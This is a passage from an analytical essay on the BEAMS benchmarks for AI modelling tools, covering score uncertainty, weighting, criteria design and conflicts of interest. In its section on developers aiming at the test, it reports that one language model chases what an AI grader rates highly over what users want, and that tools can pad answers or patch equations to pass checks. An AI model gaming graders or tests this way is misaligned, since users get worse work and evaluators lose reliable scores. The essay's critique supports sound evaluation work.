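(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²

which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 90.6%. So the interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The tool could be almost useless at causal reasoning or very good at it.

Running the same three tests a hundred times would show how much the tool's answers vary between runs, but it wouldn't solve this problem because it would still cover only three situations. To get an interval of about ten percentage points either side of the score, evaluators would need roughly 100 different tests, each with its own list of essential mechanisms. The interval is also valid only if the tests are a fair sample of real problems, and three situations chosen because someone happened to have good material on them may not be.

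The overall scores are less uncertain but still can't separate close competitors. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 45 of the 53 diagram tests in May 2026, which gives an interval of about 72% to 93% for its pass rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 44, or 83%, which is well within that interval. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

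### The same results with different weights

The overall score is the share of all tests passed, so categories with more tests count for more. Causal translation has 24 of the 53 diagram tests, or 45% of the score, while causal reasoning has three, or 6%. The numbers differ because some tests are easier to write than others. A program can generate thousands of frimbulator sentences, but experts have to agree on every list of essential mechanisms.

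An obvious alternative is to give the four categories equal weight. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average of the category scores is

(95.8 + 62.5 + 33.3 + 83.3) / 4 ≈ 68.8

and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it is

(100 + 100 + 0 + 72.2) / 4 ≈ 68.1

Claude Sonnet 4.5 moves ahead, although no test result has changed. The full ranking looks like this:

| Language model | Share of all tests passed | Equal weight per category |
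|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 84.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.0 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.1 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 71.7 | 54.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.7 | 61.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also overtakes Opus 4.5, and the two language models that tied for last place end up seven points apart.

Equal weights also favor some tests over others, making one causal reasoning test worth 8.3 points and one translation test worth about 1 point. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed just one of the three causal reasoning tests, its average would have been 76.4 and it would have come first. The new ranking gives more weight to an important quality but depends heavily on the least reliable measurement of it.

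Any total score depends on how much weight each quality gets, so someone has to choose the weights openly. Metcalf and Schoenberg recommend a separate leaderboard for each type of evaluation instead of a single total. Separate leaderboards are more useful to someone choosing a tool than either column of the table, because a modeller who only wants to turn interview notes into diagrams has no reason to care about the average.

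### When developers aim at the test

BEAMS publishes its tests, and Metcalf and Schoenberg hope that the leaderboards will encourage AI companies to build better tools for modellers by giving them a reason to raise their scores. Whether raising a score improves the tool depends on how the developer does it.

GPT-4o failed 14 translation tests in 2025 because it marked "the less, the fewer" sentences as negative links. A developer could add a line to the engine's instructions saying that this wording describes a positive link. The score might rise sharply, and the tool would be better at reading such sentences, but it might still get the sign wrong in a passage about late deliveries putting customers off. Similarly, a developer who saw which epidemic mechanisms a tool had missed could tell the engine always to include them in models of epidemics. That would raise the causal reasoning score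 without improving the tool's models of any other subject.

Scores can also become inflated without any such shortcuts. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an engine on the seven tests of repairing errors, and every version would succeed half the time in the long run. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes six or seven tests is

1 − (1 − 8/128)²⁰ ≈ 72%

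The developer keeps that version and reports a score of at least 86%, although it is no better than the other 19. Bean and colleagues warn that this kind of overfitting happens even when developers act in good faith, because they keep adopting techniques that suit a popular benchmark. Language models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, than on the original questions.

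One remedy is to keep some tests secret. Sherburn doesn't release the *TasteVal* tasks, and Baig and colleagues share theirs only on request. Secret tests would conflict with BEAMS's commitment to openness, since outsiders couldn't check whether they were fair. Using new tests for every round of scoring is a partial alternative. BEAMS could generate new frimbulator networks, but they would still use the same sentence templates unless someone wrote new ones. New causal reasoning tests would need more work from experts each time.

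Developers can also tune their tools to score well with AI graders. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A discussion engine could get better marks for its suggested building steps by listing as many as possible, because the test fails an answer that misses a step but not one that makes the useful steps hard to find.

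Optimising for a benchmark is sometimes reasonable. At Anthropic, AI agents repeatedly try ways to make language models safer and use safety benchmarks to choose among these methods. The researchers see an advantage in judging fixes by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible person's opinion. But someone still has to check that a fix works in situations unlike the ones it was tuned on. A developer of modelling tools could tune an engine on the public tests and then ask outside modellers to test it on a subject the suite doesn't cover.

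## How modellers and tool developers can choose criteria together

If developers build tools to score well on tests, the people who choose the tests strongly influence what gets built. Schoenberg and colleagues argued in 2025 that tool developers, modellers and other people with a stake in the models should choose the tests together. The best reason is that each group knows something the others don't.

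Modellers know which faults are serious. Someone who has built twenty hospital models will worry about a missing delay in hiring but not about an oddly named variable. Developers know what a program can read from a tool's output. They can point out, for example, that nobody can run an extreme-condition test on a causal loop diagram, because the diagram has no equations. Users know what happens after a model is used. For example, a planner who prepares 65 beds but needs 151 has to find places for the other patients.

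Each group would probably make a different mistake if it chose criteria alone. Developers tend to measure what is easy to measure. Schoenberg and colleagues, for example, began with the only two qualities for which they had objective measures. Modellers can agree on a standard too vague for any tool to fail, such as "good models". Users may ask for protection against the last problem they had.

Modellers disagree about which faults matter, which weakens this argument. *System Dynamics Model Types* (2026) describes judgements of model quality as subjective, with criteria that depend on each modeller's experience. It proposes sorting models by how much data analysis and quantitative rigour they need, and attaching quality criteria to each type. On that view, a classroom diagram should be tested differently from a model used to set a hospital's budget.

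Two people can invent good criteria, as Forrester and Senge did when they proposed 17 tests in 1980. A group helps more in deciding which of many reasonable criteria a tool should meet first, because that decision is of little use unless other people accept it.

### Two groups and three questions

The BEAMS Initiative started in February 2025, and its two working groups have met online every month since that June. The steering group sets priorities and the technical group writes the tests. Anyone who joins may attend either group's meetings, according to the initiative's University at Buffalo web page, *Benchmarking and Evaluating AI for Modeling and Simulation (BEAMS)*.

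The groups work through three questions, which Schoenberg and colleagues set out before the meetings began:

1. How can AI improve modelling? The steering group answers with general principles.
2. What could people measure about the tools to push them in that direction? Both groups answer this together, with a list of goals. (A goal here is roughly a criterion.)
3. How can a program measure it? The technical group answers with tests.

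The two groups then work back up the list. The technical group reports what its tests measure, and both groups compare that with the goals they agreed on, then compare the goals with the principles.

Schoenberg and colleagues gave the example of a steering group that wants AI tools to draw good causal diagrams. The steering and technical groups might choose causal reasoning as a sign of quality, and the technical group might measure it with tests that include causal translation and conformance. Both groups would then ask whether those tests capture causal reasoning. By 2026 causal reasoning had become a category of its own, with mechanisms chosen by experts, so they had evidently decided that translation and conformance weren't enough.

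Metcalf and Schoenberg list eight principles and match them with goals and tests. Arranged by principle, their scheme looks like this:

| Principle | Goals | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Reason in terms of feedback and delays; eliminate made-up content | Causal reasoning |
| Develop tools that help people | Follow the user's intent; help people understand a model's behaviour; the two goals above | Conformance, behaviour explanation, causal reasoning |
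| Increase access to modelling for all | Help people understand a model's behaviour; reason in terms of feedback and delays | Behaviour explanation |
| Complement human abilities, don't replace them | Keep the user involved; present steps that others can repeat; criticise models | Building steps, model fixes |
| Avoid bias, stereotypes and generalisations | None yet | None yet |
| Work with the modelling process, don't bypass it | Keep the user involved; present steps that others can repeat | Model iteration, building steps |
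| Deliver high quality models | Translate causal information accurately; eliminate made-up content; reason in terms of feedback and delays | Causal translation, causal reasoning |
| Use appropriate information | Reason in terms of feedback and delays; eliminate made-up content | Causal reasoning |

The table is useful because it makes the gap on bias obvious, but it also makes coverage of the other principles look better than it is. Only the six causal reasoning tests cover "do no harm". A tool could build a model with every mechanism the experts want and still harm a hospital by setting a bad default value.

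The scheme is also partly a reconstruction, because the translation and conformance tests existed before the groups first met and principles had to be found for them afterwards. Metcalf and Schoenberg say openly that they use the scheme to take stock of existing tests as well as to plan new ones.

BEAMS also sorts possible tests by modelling stage: defining the problem, planning the model, writing the equations, analysing the model, and testing policies with it. The current categories mostly cover the middle three stages. None clearly covers the first or the last, when a manager decides what question to ask and what to do about the answer.

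### One criterion from principle to revised test

The following case is an illustration. The hospital is invented, and so is the test.

The steering group starts with the aim "deliver high quality models". One of its modellers complains that AI-built models give absurd results when something runs out. The modellers and developers agree on the goal that a model should behave sensibly under extreme conditions. The developers ask how a program could check for "sensibly", so the modellers look for an indisputable case. They choose a hospital with no nurses, which can't treat anyone.

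The technical group writes a short text about a hospital with 100 nurses, who together treat 500 patients a week. Another 500 patients join the waiting list each week, and it starts at 1,000. The tool has to build a stock-and-flow model with variables named "Nurses", "Waiting list" and "Patients treated", so that the program can find them.

The program then holds the number of nurses at zero for ten weeks. It has to override the variable's equation for the whole run. Starting the nurses at zero wouldn't be enough, because a model that includes hiring would soon refill the wards. (A modeller might not think of this, but a developer would.) A model passes if:

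- it runs for all ten weeks
- the number of patients treated is zero every week
- the waiting list reaches 1,000 + 10 × 500 = 6,000.

A model that fixes treatment at 500 patients a week fails. A model with this equation passes:

patients treated = 5 × nurses

Unfortunately, so does this one:

patients treated = 500 if there is at least one nurse, and 0 otherwise

Under the second equation, a single nurse could treat 500 patients a week. A tool could easily produce this equation by patching an earlier version that failed when there were no nurses.

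The technical group reports the problem to the steering group. They decide that the goal is sound but the test tried only one extreme. To write a better rule, they need to know the most patients that one nurse could treat in a week. Nobody in either group knows, so they ask a head nurse, who puts the limit at eight. In the revised test, the program runs each model with five different numbers of nurses, and the number of patients treated must never exceed the limit:

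| Nurses | Limit | Fixed at 500 | 5 × nurses | 500 if any nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 500 | 5 | 500 |
| 10 | 80 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| 50 | 400 | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| 100 | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The patched model now fails with 1, 10 and 50 nurses.

Then a good model fails too, because its tool has added agency nurses who step in when the hospital's own nurses leave. The hospital in this model goes on treating 300 patients a week with "Nurses" at zero. One modeller argues that this model is more realistic than the one that passed. The groups could have the program remove the agency nurses as well, but it would have to recognise temporary staff under any name a tool might give them. It is easier to state in the text that the hospital can't hire agency staff. A model that includes them anyway then contradicts the text and should fail.

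The groups should keep the three models in the table and run them through the test again whenever someone edits it. If the patched model passes or the proportional one fails, the edit was a mistake.

### From 42 tests to 116

In March 2025 the suite had two categories and 42 tests. By May 2026 it had seven categories and 98 different tests. The total is 116 if the 18 conformance tests are counted twice, once for diagrams and once for stock-and-flow models.

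The growth was uneven. Fifty of the 116 tests are about made-up things such as frimbulators, and another 36 check for required names and numbers of variables and loops. Schoenberg and colleagues had identified two gaps, structural quality and usefulness, but only six tests check whether a model of a real situation contains the right mechanisms. BEAMS has done better on usefulness, with 17 tests of discussion engines.

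Schoenberg and colleagues also mentioned several additions they had in mind, so it is possible to check what became of them by July 2026:

| Idea in March 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test whether a tool can build on a user's model | 17 model iteration tests |
| Test stock-and-flow models | 46 tests |
| Test whether a tool chooses suitable parameter values | No separate category |
| Add confounding factors to the translation texts | Not in the published tests |
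| Have a second language model check for expected concepts | No separate category, but the causal reasoning tests cover some of the same ground |
| Test agent-based models | A subgroup is working on extensions |

This is a respectable record for monthly meetings, and most of the ideas still missing are the harder ones. Bias is the most serious omission, because Schoenberg and colleagues devoted much of their discussion of risks to it.

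*Evaluating the Capabilities of AI-Enabled Tools to Build and Edit Models* adds categories for modular models, bringing the total to ten. By July 2026, Metcalf and Schoenberg had also reported an annual open forum and a subgroup on the different ways people use models.

The tests are public, so other people can run them, as Leitch did on local language models. But Leitch describes some of them differently from BEAMS. Leitch says the translation texts cover subjects such as ecology and public health, and that the conformance tests forbid extra variables. Metcalf and Schoenberg say the texts are about made-up things such as frimbulators, and that extra variables are usually harmless. Leitch is a BEAMS collaborator, so an outsider could misread the scores even more easily. Someone choosing a tool for a health agency might see 23 out of 24 for translation and conclude that the tool understands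 public health. Publishing one complete example from each category beside the scores would prevent most such misunderstandings.

### What doctors did

Experts can also write criteria for individual test cases, as 262 physicians did for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health that OpenAI published in 2025. They wrote 48,562 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation, and each adds or subtracts a set number of points. For example, if a toddler has swallowed a battery, an answer might gain points for telling the parents to go to hospital and lose points for advising them to wait until morning.

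OpenAI chose the broad themes, and the physicians decided what a good answer should contain. The physicians wrote criteria for particular conversations, so they didn't first have to agree on general principles of good medical advice. For 34 especially important criteria that apply to many conversations, OpenAI relied on agreement among several physicians.

BEAMS works in the opposite direction, from principles to cases. This makes gaps such as bias easier to see, but BEAMS has produced few cases. Modellers could combine the two methods by keeping the principles and asking many more experts to write criteria for one situation each. A hospital expert might need an afternoon for this, a much smaller commitment than a monthly meeting.

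Negative points would also help with a fault in the causal reasoning tests, which ignore extra links. Suppose an expert gives five points for a link from overtime to exhaustion and deducts five for a link from patients' complaints to nurses' pay, which the expert knows is false. A tool that drew an arrow between every pair of variables would gain five points and lose five. The expert would have to predict which false links tools are likely to draw, but that shouldn't be hard after seeing a few dozen AI diagrams.

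### What climate scientists did

Since about 1990, climate scientists have run shared experiments to compare their models. AIMIP, a recent project of this type, compares AI models of the atmosphere. Each group trains its model on a weather record from 1979 to 2014, then simulates the period from late 1978 to 2024. The last ten years are the test because they weren't in the training data.

Anyone whose model fits the description may enter, and the protocol sets rules in advance for some likely disputes. A group that thinks the standard set-up puts its model at a disadvantage can submit a custom version, with or without the standard one. If a standard model can't produce every output on the list, the organisers include it only in the comparisons it has the outputs for.

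People can settle many disputes by checking which simulation came closer to the weather record, but the record doesn't show which errors matter most. One model might be more accurate on rainfall and another on temperature, so a farmer and an electricity company could reasonably prefer different models.

System dynamics modellers usually have no such record for the policies they want to test, so BEAMS can't copy the whole method. It could still copy the arrangement for custom versions, in which everybody runs one standard set-up and there is a separate list for developers who think their own settings are better.

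The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) defines benchmarking as comparing AI approaches with traditional methods as well as with each other, but the published BEAMS scores compare AI tools only with each other. Giving the causal reasoning tests to ten experienced modellers would add a useful comparison. If most of them failed, the required mechanisms would probably reflect the opinions of whoever had chosen them, and the groups should revise the tests. If nearly all of them passed, a tool's low score would be much more convincing evidence of poor causal reasoning.

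NCAR also has a testbed for AI weather forecasts, BEACON, which examines how forecasts influence people's decisions and the results of those decisions. A hospital model's usefulness would also depend largely on these effects. Weather forecasts are easier to check, because forecasters know by the next day whether it rained.

Metcalf and Schoenberg don't describe a vote or any other procedure for settling disputes within BEAMS. Working without one may be good enough while the groups are small and friendly. Once a company can lose customers over a low score, the groups will need a written procedure, which would be easier to agree on beforehand.

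### Can monthly meetings keep up with AI?

None of the eleven language models in the March 2025 study was among the seven that Metcalf and Schoenberg scored in May 2026. A group that takes six months to agree on a test may find that the tools it had in mind no longer exist. *MLCommons Science Benchmarks* says more generally that traditional, static benchmarks are losing relevance because AI models, data and uses keep changing.

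Criteria stay useful much longer than tests, though. A simulated hospital with no nurses should treat no patients, however good language models become. Tests may become too easy as language models improve, but the technical group can make them harder by writing longer texts or trying more extremes, without asking the steering group to reconsider the goal. The groups don't need to meet to rerun the tests on a new language model.

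This answers the objection only where the groups have already agreed on a criterion. By July 2026 they had been meeting for a year without producing a test for bias, and people were using the tools throughout. The sd-ai project had also begun to include agents, while the published test categories still covered only engines for drawing, calculation or conversation. In cases like these, it would be better to publish a rough test early and label it provisional, so that people have something specific to criticise.

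### Developers who grade their own tools

Schoenberg works for isee systems and helped write the tests, the engines and both of the main papers about them. isee systems hosts the version of sd-ai that its Stella software uses by default. Thirteen of the 30 collaborators that the University at Buffalo lists have a company affiliation. They include people from AnyLogic, isee systems and Ventana Systems, which all sell simulation software. The three collaborators from Virginia Tech helped build SDBot.

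When the people who build a tool also write its tests, they are likely to put the same views about what makes a good model into both, even if nobody cheats. For example, the instructions in the sd-ai engine stress feedback, and many of the conformance tests require a minimum number of feedback loops. Both choices are reasonable in system dynamics, but a developer with a different idea of a good diagram would start at a disadvantage.

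Since April 2025 the university has hosted the project's code, partly so that it wouldn't belong to any one software company. The open licence lets anyone inspect and rerun the tests. These measures make it hard to change a score secretly, but they don't affect who chooses the criteria.

Independent checks are also scarce. Leitch's study has new results for local models, but its diagram scores for the four cloud language models that appear in both studies probably came from the BEAMS leaderboard. Those scores are exactly the same in every category, which is unlikely in separate tests because language models vary from run to run.

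The people involved published their own engine's poor results at repairing faulty models, which is some evidence that they aren't lenient with their own work. So far the leaderboards rank language models from companies such as Google and Anthropic, and isee systems has no obvious reason to favour any of them. The conflict of interest will matter more if BEAMS starts to compare Stella's tools with a rival's. Involving several software firms will help then, because each can object to a test that favours another, though they may all still prefer criteria that AI tools can meet.

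Developers should stay involved because they know a lot about what can go wrong in a test, as the hospital example suggests. They are involved in medicine too. OpenAI organised HealthBench and then used it to compare its own models with competitors', and its o3 model came first. A workable rule would let developers propose and build tests but leave the final decision on a pass rule to people with no product in that category. The leaderboard could also state who wrote each test and who employs those writers.

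### Who isn't in the meetings

Most of the BEAMS collaborators work for universities or companies. The universities are in the United States, Norway and the United Kingdom, and four of the company members work for the consultancy PwC. The collaborator whose background is closest to a hospital planner's is affiliated with both the Veterans Health Administration and Stanford. Nobody represents a company that makes leading language models, although the first of the initiative's two motivating questions is how to get such companies to build responsible tools for modellers.

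The people whom models describe, such as nurses, patients and care home residents, aren't obviously represented either. Some collaborators have thought hard about this problem, including Donald Martin, who led the 2020 paper on participatory modelling. Metcalf and Schoenberg want to include stakeholders of all kinds, and ended their July 2026 talk with an open invitation to join.

An open invitation mostly attracts people who have the time and the interest. A nurse who works nights is unlikely to join a monthly video call about evaluation categories. Taking small, specific questions to the people affected would probably work better. Somebody could show nurses two faulty hospital models, one that underestimates resignations and one that overestimates them, and ask which mistake would do more harm. The nurses wouldn't need to know what a stock or a flow is, and the technical group would learn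 from their answer which error to penalise more heavily.

A larger and more varied group will take longer to agree, which is a problem because the tools change quickly. This is another reason to ask outsiders specific questions rather than invite them to every meeting.

### Criteria that change when people see the results

People often don't know what they want from a tool until they see what it produces. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift", based on a study of nine practitioners who were writing tests for AI outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, and the grading led them to revise those criteria.

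This is awkward for anyone who wants to fix the criteria before scoring the tools. If the groups change a rule after seeing the scores, last year's results are no longer comparable with this year's. They might also be changing the rule to help a tool they favour.

But refusing to change a rule would be worse, because the patched model in the hospital example would then keep passing. The groups were right to revise that test, because they could explain the fault to someone who had never heard of the tool: one nurse can't treat 500 patients in a week. Dropping the case with 50 nurses because a popular tool keeps failing it would be different, since the reason for that change depends on the tool.

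To help keep revisions fair, the groups could number each version of a test and leave it unchanged during a round of scoring. When they revise a rule, they could look at the simulation models without knowing which tool built them. They could then rescore the older tools under the new rule and publish both sets of results. Automated tests make rescoring easy, unless an AI company has withdrawn the language model that a tool used.

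### Letting AI draft the criteria

Language models could speed this up by drafting the criteria. Shankar and colleagues' tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria, has the user grade some sample outputs, and then selects the automated tests that agree best with the user's grades. A steering group could start from a similar draft, since people usually find it easier to criticise a list than to write one.

The experts may criticise only what is on the list. If a language model's list for nurse shortages left out pay at the hospital across town, they might approve everything else without noticing the omission.

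If one language model drafts the criteria, builds the simulation model and marks the result, the evaluation also risks being circular. Schoenberg and colleagues address part of this problem in their plan to check AI diagrams for expected concepts, which uses a different language model from the one that drew the diagram. This helps, though the two may still miss the same problems.

AI tools seem better suited to finding flaws in criteria than to choosing them. A developer could ask a language model for a hundred hospital models that pass the test but are still absurd. Most of the attempts might be useless, but each success would reveal an error that the test misses, and a person needs only a few seconds to see that one nurse can't treat 500 patients. Nobody can check a list of criteria drafted by a language model that quickly, because it may omit something that only the nurses know.
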